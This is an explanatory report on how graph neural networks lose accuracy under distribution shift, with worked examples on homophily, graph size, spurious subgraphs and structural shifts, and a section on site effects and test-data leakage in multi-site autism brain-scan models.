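# Graph neural networks under distribution shift in medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and criminal justice

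## What is a graph neural network, and when have its data shifted?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a set of things and the links between them. The things might be the atoms of a molecule, the regions of a brain, the cars at a junction or the defendants in a court's records. What a GNN computes for one brain region depends partly on the regions linked to it. Other neural networks take in a list of numbers or a grid of pixels, without the links. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default model wherever data come with links, used for tasks from recommending products to forecasting the world's weather.

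Like any model that learns from data, a GNN can become less accurate when the cases it is used on differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The model's confidence may stay high even as its accuracy falls. How much harm this causes depends on what people use the model for. It could be considerable in medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and criminal justice, the three sectors this report covers.

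### From a graph to a prediction

A graph has nodes (the things) and edges (the links between them). Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it. If the node is a brain region, one feature might be its average activity during a scan. A table called the adjacency matrix records the edges. It has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 where none does. In some graphs, weights replace the 1s to show how strong each link is, or each type of link has its own matrix.

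Almost every GNN works by message passing, in which each node collects its neighbours' representations, combines them and uses the result to update its own. In a toy example, four brain regions, A, B, C and D, are connected by edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, and each has a single feature, with values 1, 3, 5 and 8 respectively.

One layer of message passing has three steps. First, each edge carries a message, here the neighbour's current number, so A receives 3 from B and 5 from C. The layer then aggregates the messages at each node, here by taking their mean, which for A is 4. Finally, the layer updates each node by mixing its own number with that aggregate. With a weight of one half on each, A's number changes from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The other three nodes go through the same steps at the same time.

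| Node | Row of the adjacency matrix (A, B, C, D) | Feature | Mean of neighbours | Value after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | (1 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 4 | 4.5 |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

A real layer would also apply a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero, which would leave these four values alone. The weights of one half are made up for the example. In practice training sets the weights, each node has a whole vector of numbers, and the weights fill a matrix. The graph convolutional network (GCN), whose formula Bahi calls the most used equation in the field, packs a layer into one line:

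H′ = σ(Â H W)

Here H holds the current representations, one row per node, and H′ holds the new ones. Â is the adjacency matrix after adding a link from each node to itself and scaling down the entries for nodes with many links. W is the matrix of learned weights, and σ is the nonlinear function.

With each additional layer, a node's value also depends on nodes one edge further away. A second layer with the same weights changes A from 2.5 to 3.125, and this new value depends partly on D, although no edge joins A to D. If D had started at 2 instead of 8, A would have ended at 2.875.

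The mean of a node's neighbours doesn't depend on their order, and the same weights apply at every node. A trained network can therefore take a graph of any size or shape and return an answer, however little the graph resembles those in training, because its computation includes no check for resemblance.

That answer may concern a single node or the whole graph. In a node-level task, the network makes a prediction for each node, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend or where a car will be in a few seconds. In a graph-level task, it makes one prediction for the entire graph, such as whether a brain scan shows signs of a disease. This takes an extra step, the readout, which combines all the node representations into one. Averaging the last column of the table gives 4.125, and a classifier would use that number to make its prediction. The same disease can be studied as either kind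 of task, because some researchers turn each patient's brain into a graph while others make each patient a node in one large graph of similar patients.

The meaning of a reported accuracy also depends on the type of test. In a transductive test, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges available and only their labels missing. In an inductive test, the model has to handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. Bahi points out that deployment is nearly always inductive, since new users and sensors keep appearing. A model with a good transductive score can still fail in deployment if it has memorised positions in one graph instead of learning patterns that transfer.

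### What counts as a shift

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, a survey in the November 2025 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, define the problem in terms of two distributions. Write G for the input graph and Y for its label. The training examples come from a joint distribution P_train(G, Y), and the examples in use come from P_test(G, Y). The data have shifted when

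P_train(G, Y) ≠ P_test(G, Y).

Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Nobody knows the test distribution, P_test, during training.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is the baseline for methods that aim to do better under shift. ERM picks the weights that minimise the average error on the training examples. This average is a fairly good estimate of the average error in use if the training set is large enough and has the same distribution as the data met in use, but it is unreliable if the distributions differ. Each kind of case affects the average in proportion to its frequency in the training data, so rare cases have little influence on the weights. ERM also favours any pattern that lowers the average error, including patterns with no lasting connection to the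 label.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) illustrate such a pattern in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph models. They coloured handwritten digits in graph form so that in training each colour mostly went with a particular digit, then changed the pairing for the test. A model can get a low training error by relying on colour alone, but it will then misread test digits even when their shapes are clear. The medical equivalent would be a collection of scans in which most of the sick patients happened to be scanned on one machine.

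Gui and colleagues divide shifts into two types, according to which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) changes. Here X is the whole input, features and edges together.

- In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while P(Y | X) stays the same. A hospital might take in older patients than the training hospital did, although a given scan still means the same thing at both.
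- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. A court system might start a support programme for people on bail, after which the same criminal record goes with a lower chance of a new offence.

A hospital can notice covariate shift from the inputs alone, but it can detect a pure concept shift only once outcomes are known, because the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

Covariate shift and concept shift seldom occur separately in real data, and a new hospital or city will probably bring both. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the concept shifts in their own benchmark inevitably change the inputs somewhat. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that the benchmark's shifts can be properly created only on synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones. Definitions also vary. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning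 under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also counts a change in P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs for a given label, as concept shift.

Asking which part of the graph has changed may help more when checking a particular graph. Node features shift when, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner and the new one measures slightly higher activity in every brain region. Graph size shifts when a driving model trained on suburban junctions with five or six road users is used at a city crossing with sixty.

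A graph's edge structure can shift even when its features stay the same. Many brain graphs have an edge wherever the activity of two regions correlates strongly enough, and a second hospital may use a lower threshold. If this adds an edge between A and D in the four-region example, A's value after one layer rises from 2.5 to about 3.2, though no region's activity has changed. Homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, can also shift, and the accuracy of many GNNs depends on it.

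The remaining case is a shift in label balance, which can make a model's flags less reliable even when its flagging rates stay the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of the defendants who would commit a violent crime if released, and 10% of those who would not. If one defendant in five would commit such a crime, about 69% of the flags are right. In a district where only one in twenty would, the same flagging rates mean that only about 32% are right.

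These changes can occur together. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, give the example of forecasting a pandemic from a graph whose nodes are counties or countries and whose edges are migration paths. Outbreaks reach different places at different times, so the model may train on some regions and forecast for others. A very inaccurate forecast can misdirect medical resources.

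### Why a random split hides a shift

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them and score the model on the rest. Shuffling gives both parts the same distribution. If the data came from three hospitals, both parts will normally include all three, along with their scanners, their patients and any accidental link between scanner and diagnosis. A model that relies on that link will score well. The test therefore measures how well the model does on more data from the same three hospitals, but not how well it will do at a fourth.

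A random split is an even easier test for node-level tasks on a single graph, because many test nodes have training nodes as neighbours, and message passing uses information from those neighbours directly.

The remedy is to make the training and test sets differ in the way one expects the data to shift. This requires knowing which environment each example came from, where an environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one city. In medicine, this leads to the leave-one-site-out test, in which researchers train on all sites but one, test on the site they left out, and repeat this for every site. Data can also be split by time. In one test, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) trains a model on a network of scientific papers published up to 2010 and tests it on papers from 2017 onwards.

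Some of the cleanest evidence that the split affects performance comes from chemistry, where a "scaffold" split keeps molecules with certain core structures out of training. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) compares scaffold splits with random splits of exactly the same size on six molecular datasets, so the amount of training data cannot explain the result. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A GCN did worse under the scaffold split on five of the six datasets. Each split had only one untuned run, so the size of any one drop is unreliable, but the direction is fairly consistent.

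The benchmark by Gui and colleagues is much larger, with 11 datasets, 51 splits and ten training methods, and it too shows significant gaps between in-distribution and OOD results. However, Gui and colleagues designed the splits to produce a substantial gap. Their results establish that GNNs can fail badly under shift, but are weaker evidence of how badly a GNN would fail at a typical new site. Measuring that requires tests at real sites.

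### What the high-stakes claim rests on

In many applications, people notice a shift soon enough to limit the damage. An online shop, for example, can see within days that customers have stopped clicking on its recommendations, and retrain the model. This is much harder in medicine, driving and criminal justice. A fatal crash is irreversible, and a missed tumour may surface years later at another hospital, where no one connects it with the original prediction. When a judge detains a defendant because of a high predicted risk, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so a false alarm may never be recognised. Because feedback is so slow or incomplete, people have to rely on the test score from before deployment, which a random split can inflate.

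Surveys of the field use these sectors to explain why the research matters. Li and colleagues call it "of paramount importance" to develop methods that generalise under shift, especially for high-stakes applications such as criminal justice, autonomous driving and medical detection. Zhang and colleagues name finance and healthcare, citing Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues name finance, healthcare and transportation, and write that graph models are already used extensively there.

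The three works that Li and colleagues cite for medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and criminal justice are all research studies without a reported deployment, and one doesn't involve a graph model. They therefore don't show that GNNs are in use in clinics, cars or courts.

In criminal justice, *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) proposes a training method that makes a GNN's predictions fairer and less sensitive to small random changes in the data. The paper tests the method on research datasets, including the Bail graph of 18,876 US defendants, and reports no use by any court. Small random changes are also a milder test than moving a model to another jurisdiction.

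In autonomous driving, *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), from Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto, introduces LaneGCN. The model predicts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. It cuts the lanes on a detailed map into short segments and treats each segment as a node, with four adjacency matrices for the segments before, after, to the left and to the right. Road users are nodes too. Information passes from road users to lanes, along the lanes, back to the road users and finally among the road users, so a blocked lane can affect the forecast for a car some way behind it. LaneGCN clearly beat earlier methods on Argoverse, a public motion forecasting benchmark that uses recorded data, but the paper does not report testing the model on board a moving vehicle.

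For medical detection, Li and colleagues cite *COVID-19 Detection Through Transfer Learning Using Multimodal Imaging Data* (Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), which adapted VGG19, a convolutional network that works on grids of pixels, to public collections of lung images. The network reached a precision of up to 86% on X-rays, 100% on ultrasound and 84% on CT scans. The study provides no evidence about GNNs, but it shows how the choice of data can inflate measured accuracy. The COVID-19 X-rays came from websites and journal articles and varied widely in quality. When the team paired them with a carefully curated set of other chest X-rays, accuracy was "unrealistically high", presumably because the network could tell the two collections apart without detecting disease. The team then switched to a source whose images looked more like the COVID-19 ones.

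## Why does a graph neural network fail when the graph changes?

A GNN can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, as the COVID-19 network apparently did, but message passing also gives it weaknesses of its own. Its prediction for a node depends on how similar the neighbours are, how many there are and how accurate their data are. Any of these can change in a new graph even if the node itself stays the same.

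### When neighbours stop being alike

The effect of homophily is the easiest to calculate, at least for a very simple network. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses a random graph whose nodes belong to two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each node carries one number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean r in class +1 or −r in class −1, and standard deviation σ. (This σ is not the nonlinear function in the GCN formula.) Each neighbour of a node shares its class with probability h, the homophily. The network averages the numbers of a node's d neighbours and predicts class +1 if the average is positive.

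Take a node in class +1. A neighbour contributes r on average if it shares the node's class and −r if it does not, which gives an expected contribution of hr − (1 − h)r = (2h − 1)r. Neighbours differ from one another for two reasons. Their classes vary, which adds a variance of 4h(1 − h)r², and the noise adds σ². Averaging over d independent neighbours leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by d:

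mean = (2h − 1)r

variance = (4h(1 − h)r² + σ²) / d

With enough neighbours, the average is close to normally distributed. The network's accuracy is then Φ(mean / √variance), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If r = σ = 1, d = 10 and the training graph has h = 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.164. The mean is then 1.48 standard deviations above zero, so the network classifies about 93% of nodes correctly. A classifier that ignores the graph and uses only the node's own number is correct Φ(1) = 84% of the time. Using the edges therefore raises accuracy by nine percentage points, as long as homophily stays at 0.8.

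| Homophily h | Mean for class +1 | Variance | Accuracy from neighbours alone | Accuracy with the node's own number added | Accuracy without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.164 | 93% | 95% | 84% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 59% | 67% | 84% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.184 | 18% | 25% | 84% |

Below a homophily of about 0.71, the network does worse than the classifier without the graph. At 0.3 it does much worse than a coin toss, because most neighbours belong to the other class and pull the average to the wrong side of zero. With 40 neighbours instead of ten, accuracy at the same homophily falls to about 3%, because averaging removes the noise that occasionally produced a right answer.

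The first network fails because it keeps applying a rule that suited only its training graph. Low homophily alone doesn't cause the failure, since a network trained at h = 0.3 would learn the opposite rule, predicting class −1 when the average is positive, and would be right about 82% of the time.

This model is very simplified, with two balanced classes, normally distributed features, a single round of averaging, a linear classifier and the same homophily everywhere. The normal approximation matters little in this example, since an exact calculation for ten neighbours gives the same accuracies to within a percentage point. Leaving out the node's own number matters more. A GCN includes it, which makes the failure less severe but doesn't prevent it, as shown in the fifth column of the table, which uses Bahi's formula for that case. Bahi expects the formulas to hold only qualitatively for deep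 nonlinear networks.

In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained six GNNs and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that doesn't use the edges, on five real-world datasets, with 30 runs for each combination. They grouped test nodes by homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class. On PubMed, a network of medical papers linked by citations, the GCN's accuracy on nodes that shared a class with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours was 37 percentage points below its overall accuracy. The MLP's accuracy on the same nodes was 21 points below its overall accuracy, so these nodes are harder to classify even without the graph, but using the graph widened the gap. On ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, the gaps were 52 points for the GCN and 27 for the MLP. In both networks, the MLP beat every GNN on these nodes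 when each class counted equally.

The simple model also implies that a GNN trained on a graph with low homophily should fail on nodes with mostly same-class neighbours. Ness and colleagues found no clear sign of this. On a graph of Amazon products where most neighbours differ in class, the rare nodes with same-class neighbours were easier for all seven models. Both groups of nodes belong to the same graph, so comparing them doesn't quite test how a model handles a new one. In a smaller experiment that came closer to such a test, the team rewired the edges without retraining the networks, and performance rose whenever nodes became more homophilic.

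The team also tested whether message passing destroys the information needed for these difficult nodes. They froze the message-passing layers and retrained only the classifier, giving more weight to whichever group of nodes had the largest error. In 13 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with clear enough results, this achieved more than 70% of the improvement from retraining the whole network. Much of the information had therefore survived message passing, but the original classifier was using it badly. The improvement often came with lower accuracy on the other nodes.

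### Why the same shift can hurt a graph model more

In the worked example, the classifier without the graph stayed at 84% throughout because the relationship between a node's own number and its label never changed. Zhu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift*, prove a theorem about this contrast for a one-layer GCN on the same kind of random graph. They use "conditional shift" to mean a change in P(Y | X), which Gui and colleagues call concept shift. They measure it as the share of nodes in the new graph whose most likely label, given the model's representation, differs from what it would have been in the old graph.

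If only homophily changes, this share is zero for a model that ignores edges, since a node's own features still indicate the same label. It can be above zero for a GCN, because the same neighbourhood average may now indicate the other class. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the GCN always makes conditional shift worse in this case, which is slightly too strong because their measure counts only nodes whose most likely label flips. In the worked example, it would count the reversal at h = 0.3 but not the loss at h = 0.55, where a positive average still favours class +1, but far more weakly.

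The second part of their result concerns features, where the architecture itself causes the failure. Averaging over D neighbours shrinks random noise by a factor of √D, which is largely why GNNs work so well. But an error common to all nodes passes through the average unchanged, so its size relative to the noise grows by a factor of √D.

Suppose a new scanner adds 0.5 to every node's number in the example with h = 0.8 and ten neighbours. The accuracy of the classifier without the graph drops from 84% to 81%. The network that averages neighbours drops from 93% to 80%, more than four times as much, and ends up slightly less accurate. Such an error is more dangerous when homophily is low, because the two classes' averages are then closer to the boundary and a smaller shift can move one of them across it.

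Zhu and colleagues checked the theory by training an MLP and two GCNs on a synthetic graph. On the training distribution, the GCNs made almost no errors, while the MLP was wrong about 20% of the time. As they raised the share of edges between classes, or shifted the features further, the GCNs lost more accuracy than the MLP, and under large shifts the GCNs did no better than the MLP. The theorem covers only one layer of message passing.

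### Larger graphs and busier nodes

The examples so far have taken the mean of the neighbours' messages. Many GNNs add the messages up instead, which lets them count neighbours but makes their internal values grow with the number of links. The driving model was trained on junctions with six road users and then used at a crossing with sixty. If every road user is linked to every other and each message is about 1, each node's sum is about 5 in training and 59 at the crossing. A readout that adds up all the nodes makes the difference larger still. The network was never trained to produce sensible answers for values that large.

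*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) explains why training on small graphs can leave behaviour on large ones undetermined. It describes a node by its d-pattern, where d is now the number of steps outwards rather than the number of neighbours. If all nodes start with the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, or number of neighbours. Its 2-pattern is its degree and those of its neighbours, and so on. A GNN with d layers must give the same output to any two nodes with the same d-pattern, but one can build a slightly deeper GNN that gives any chosen output for each pattern separately.

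Correct answers on familiar patterns therefore don't constrain answers on new ones. If every graph in the test distribution contains at least one unfamiliar pattern, there is a GNN that solves the task perfectly in training but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph.

For example, a graph neural network can count a graph's edges by computing each node's degree in the first layer, then adding the degrees and halving the total in the readout. Another network could do the same for degrees up to 20 but give wrong values for higher degrees. If no training node has more than 20 neighbours, the two networks have the same training error.

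That proves only that bad solutions exist, and training might avoid them. To test this, Yehudai and colleagues generated random graphs, labelled them with a randomly chosen "teacher" GNN, and trained a second GNN of the same type to reproduce the labels. This guaranteed that there was a solution correct for every graph size. They trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of being linked, and tested on graphs of up to 150 nodes. Training error was practically zero, but test error grew steadily with the size of the graph.

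Most of the loss in accuracy on larger graphs came from a change in degree, the number of neighbours each node has, rather than from size itself. With a fixed 30% chance of a link, average degree rises from about 14 to 45 as the graph grows from 45 to 150 nodes. The networks performed much better on large graphs when the chance of a link was lowered to keep average degree constant. On graphs of 100 nodes, error was lowest when the chance of a link was 15%, which gives about the same average degree as in training.

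The team also tried seven real datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, training on the smallest half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on small graphs held out from training and 63.5% on large ones. Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five datasets and rose slightly on the other two. The mismatch in local patterns doesn't predict the losses very well. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on data from the streaming site Twitch, where small and large graphs had practically no patterns in common, and by 9.6 points on a molecular dataset with far more overlap.

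Taking averages doesn't remove the problem either. In the benchmark by Gui and colleagues, the accuracy of a GCN, which scales down messages from well-connected nodes, fell from 77.5% to 58.9% on a citation network when the test papers had more or fewer links than those in the training range. Testing on papers from different years in the same network lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 71.1%. Papers with many links probably differ from other papers in more than their degree, so the aggregation step may not explain all of the larger drop.

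### Subgraphs that merely accompany the label

Part of a graph's structure can be misleading in the same way as the colours of the handwritten digits. Researchers study this with artificial graphs made of two joined parts, a small motif that determines the label and a larger base that doesn't affect it. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a dataset of this type called Spurious-Motif. According to *TopInG* (2025), the motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, the base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, and the designers deliberately attach certain motifs mostly to certain bases.

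*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) uses a similar dataset, in which a parameter γ sets the strength of the link. A cycle is attached to a tree with probability 2γ/3 + 1/3, and to each of the other two bases with probability (1 − γ)/3. Houses are paired with ladders and grids with wheels in the same way. At γ = 0, every motif is equally likely on every base. At γ = 0.9, each motif appears on its favoured base 93% of the time. If the three motifs are equally common, a model that predicts the motif from the base alone will be right 93% of the time in training, but only 33% of the time on a test set with γ = 0. Ordinary training can easily produce such a model, since nothing in the training data marks the base as irrelevant.

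*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* provides evidence that the base does carry usable information. It reports how uncertain predictions were when they used only the parts of the graph that the method had classified as spurious. They scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 is complete certainty and 1.10 is an even split among three labels. Some of that confidence may come from pieces of the real motif that the method misclassified as spurious.

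Gui and colleagues built a cleaner version, called GOOD-Motif, that tests two kinds of change in the base separately. It has five bases (wheel, tree, ladder, star and path) and three motifs (house, cycle and crane), and the motif alone determines the label. One set of splits changes which bases go with which motifs. Another keeps bases unrelated to labels but tests on types of base that never occurred in training. The dataset also has both kinds of split for the size of the base.

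| Change between training and test | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bases go with different motifs | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sizes go with different motifs | 91.7% | 70.8% |
| New kinds of base | 92.6% | 68.7% |
| New sizes | 92.3% | 51.7% |

In the third row's split, the base did not help predict the label during training, so the network had no shortcut to learn. It still lost 24 points, so removing shortcuts clearly isn't enough to make a GNN robust. Message passing mixes information from the motif and the base, and the readout combines all the nodes, so an unfamiliar base can change the final representation even when the motif is intact. Breaking a misleading association caused a drop less than half as large. But the splits differ in other ways too, and the association in training was only partial, so this ranking might not hold elsewhere.

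In a medical graph, a connection pattern produced by one hospital's image processing could act as the base. This might go unnoticed because no label marks which part of the graph is the motif.

### Errors that pass between nodes

Sometimes only part of a graph changes, such as when one case is measured incorrectly. Message passing spreads the error to the predictions for connected cases, whereas in a classifier without edges it would affect only the prediction for that case.

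The four brain regions in the first section had values 1, 3, 5 and 8. If a fault adds 12 to the value at C, one layer of message passing spreads the error to all four regions, leaving C and D too high by 6 and A and B too high by 3. D's error is larger than A's or B's because C is its only neighbour. If a node had ten neighbours, including C, the average of its neighbours would contain only a tenth of the error. Well-connected nodes therefore have some protection against isolated faults, but not against a fault that all their neighbours share, as in the scanner example.

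The error spreads further with more layers. Bahi gives this as one reason why standard methods for estimating accuracy without labels do badly on graphs, since a node is also affected by shift in its neighbourhood. The paper doesn't measure how much this spreading contributes. In a driving model such as LaneGCN, where information passes between road users, one wrongly located car could in principle distort the forecasts for several others.

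### Which structural changes cost the most accuracy

All these mechanisms can operate together in a real graph. To measure how much accuracy models can lose, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, devised a way to create a structural shift in any existing dataset. They score every node on some structural property and sort the nodes by score. They treat the half at one end as familiar and draw the training nodes from it at random. The 40% at the other end form the shifted test set, and the remaining 10% separate the two.

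They used three scores, the first two of which imitate ways in which people collect labels:

- Popularity uses PageRank, a measure of how often someone following links at random would land on a node. People often label well-known web pages or highly cited papers first, then apply the model to obscure ones.
- Locality uses a version of PageRank in which the walk keeps restarting from one important node. Training nodes then come from the region around it, as happens when someone collects data by following links outwards from a starting point.
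- Density uses the share of pairs among a node's neighbours that are themselves linked. The team chose it because each such link completes a triangle with the node, and most standard GNNs cannot count triangles. Training nodes come from tightly knit neighbourhoods and test nodes from loose ones.

The team tested a GNN trained in the ordinary way on eight graphs of citations, co-authors and products bought together. They also checked whether its predictions were less certain for shifted nodes than for familiar ones, measuring uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. In the last column below, 50% means that uncertainty distinguishes shifted nodes from familiar ones no better than chance.

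| Shift | Average drop in accuracy | Largest drop | Chance that a shifted node has the higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 10.0% | 81% |
| Locality | 13.6% | 30.9% | 86% |
| Density | 5.5% | 17.1% | 52% |

Locality was by far the most damaging shift, although its effect varied a lot between graphs. Accuracy fell by 31% on a network of photographic products but by only 1% on a network of computer scientists. Zhu and colleagues report a comparable loss on PubMed, where a biased selection of training nodes reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 63.4%.

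The density shift reduced accuracy less on average, but it is worrying because the network's uncertainty gave almost no warning of it. On the largest graph the figure was 36%, so the network was usually more certain about the shifted nodes. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inability to count triangles. A later section considers whether better measures of uncertainty could give a usable warning.

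The team then compared six training methods, several of them designed for shift. Two fairly simple ones had the best average ranks on the shifted nodes under all three shifts. One was Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, and the other was an ensemble, which combines several networks trained from different random starts. A more elaborate method that generates artificial environments during training never ranked better than third. Simple measures also worked best for detecting popularity and locality shifts, where the entropy of a single network's predictions or the disagreement within an ensemble beat more specialised estimates of uncertainty.

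Improving accuracy, however, often made shifted nodes harder to detect. The team changed the basic network so that each node's own information stayed more separate from its neighbours', partly by using two message-passing layers instead of three. On nodes shifted in popularity, the new design was more accurate on five of seven graphs and tied on two, but its uncertainty was worse at identifying shifted nodes on all seven. Results for locality were similar but weaker. A network that represents unfamiliar nodes much like familiar ones can classify them better, but the similarity also makes the two harder to tell apart. Density was a partial exception, since accuracy improved on five graphs and detection also improved on four. Detection there had been close to random with the basic network, so it had little room to get worse.

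Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts are artificial and that natural ones would be preferable where they exist. None of the graphs comes from a hospital, a road or a court. The results help show which kinds of structural change to look for in those settings, but they can't be used to predict how much performance would drop.

### Do larger models help?

In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger networks, which can fit more complicated patterns, also cope better with unfamiliar graphs. They compared small and large versions of a GCN and of a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The networks ranged from about 1,000 to 530,000 parameters. Each predicted a number for every node, and the team repeated each test with ten random seeds.

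All the data were synthetic. Every node had six normally distributed features and a label equal to a weighted sum of those features plus a little noise. Edges connected it to the five nodes with the most similar features. For the shifted test, the team moved the average of the features by about five standard deviations and changed their spread. Because the relation between features and labels stayed the same, this very large shift was purely a covariate shift.

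| Network | Parameters | Squared error, no shift | Squared error, shifted | Increase | Correlation with true labels, no shift → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GCN | 1,000 | 2.77 | 691 | 249 times | 0.81 → 0.18 |
| Large GCN | 66,000 | 3.45 | 457 | 133 times | 0.75 → 0.09 |
| Small GAT | 5,000 | 2.54 | 805 | 316 times | 0.84 → 0.23 |
| Large GAT | 530,000 | 3.42 | 165 | 48 times | 0.80 → 0.21 |

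All four networks failed. Error rose by a factor of 48 to 316, and correlation with the true labels fell by 73% to 89%. Yan and colleagues conclude that extra capacity doesn't make up for a severe mismatch in the data. That seems right, but the large networks still had lower error under shift than the small ones. The large GAT had about a fifth of the small GAT's error, and the large GCN had about two thirds of the small GCN's. These differences are uncertain because the shifted errors varied so much between runs. The large networks also had more layers and added dropout and batch normalisation in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

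The failure looks less serious because a shift of five standard deviations is so large that a simple check of the incoming features would catch it. The study also had no intermediate levels, so it doesn't measure how accuracy declines under the smaller shifts that a hospital or city is likely to meet. But the task was very easy, which makes the failure look more serious. Each label was just a weighted sum of the node's own features, and the flexible networks fitted the training range without learning that rule. Ordinary linear regression without the graph should have kept working almost perfectly, however far the features moved.

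Adding layers is one way to make a network larger, but it has a poor record in the other experiments. Yehudai and colleagues found that deeper networks performed worse on larger graphs. This fits their theory, because each extra layer lets the network distinguish more patterns, which makes a test graph more likely to contain patterns absent from the training graphs. The networks in all these studies are small by current standards, and none was pretrained on many different graphs. Ness and colleagues list as an open question whether large models pretrained in that way have the same trouble with unusual neighbourhoods.

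## Do medical graph models still work at a new hospital or scanner?

Much of the evidence comes from autism research, because scientists have pooled brain scans from many hospitals and universities and can test a model on each site in turn. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behaviour, which takes hours and specialist training, so a diagnosis from a ten-minute scan would be useful. But GNNs trained on brain scans do only moderately better than chance when researchers keep the test site strictly separate from the training data. Some studies that also use questionnaire answers report accuracies of 95% to 100%.

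### From a brain scan to a graph

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, turned each person's fMRI scan into a graph. They divided the brain into 116 regions with a standard anatomical atlas and averaged the signal within each region at each moment. They calculated how closely the signals in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 6,670 correlations. Each region became a node, and its 20 strongest correlations became edges, which connected about 23% of all pairs. A node's features were its correlations with every region, plus eight statistics of its own signal, such as the mean and the range. The GNN used this graph to predict whether the person had autism.

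The edges are estimates that depend on the scanner as well as the brain. Suppose the activity of two regions has a true correlation of 0.6. If the scanner adds random noise to each region separately, with half the variance of the real signal, the measured correlation falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If the same noise affects both regions, as it might when the head moves, the measured correlation rises to (0.6 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.73. Noise also varies across the brain, so a different scanner can change which of a region's connections appear strongest. A shorter scan makes every correlation estimate less precise.

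Most autism studies use the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection of scans. After quality checks, its first release has 871 usable participants from 17 sites, 403 with autism and 468 without. New York University (NYU) contributed 172 people and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) only 11. The share with autism ranges from 30% to 64% across sites, so sites differ in label balance as well as in scanners. Ubaida and colleagues found that site accounts for most of the variation in the correlations. A model can therefore learn mostly site differences and little about autism.

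### How test data leak into training

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model before the test. Ubaida and colleagues looked for leakage in the code of an autism screening system that combined a GNN for brain scans with two questionnaire datasets. The system had a reported balanced accuracy of 99.9%, which is the average of its accuracy on people with autism and its accuracy on people without. The team found five leaks and fixed them step by step.

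| Leak closed | What the system's developers had done | Balanced accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.9% |
| Label contained in the input | Included questionnaires whose total score determined the label | 63.7% |
| Test site used to choose the network, and outputs made from labels | Kept the version that did best on the test site, and generated some "predictions" at random around the true label | 55.7% |
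| Combination fitted to test cases | Chose the weights for combining several models on the same people used to score the result | 64.6% |
| Test site used in site correction | Adjusted for differences between sites with the test site's scans included | 63.2% |

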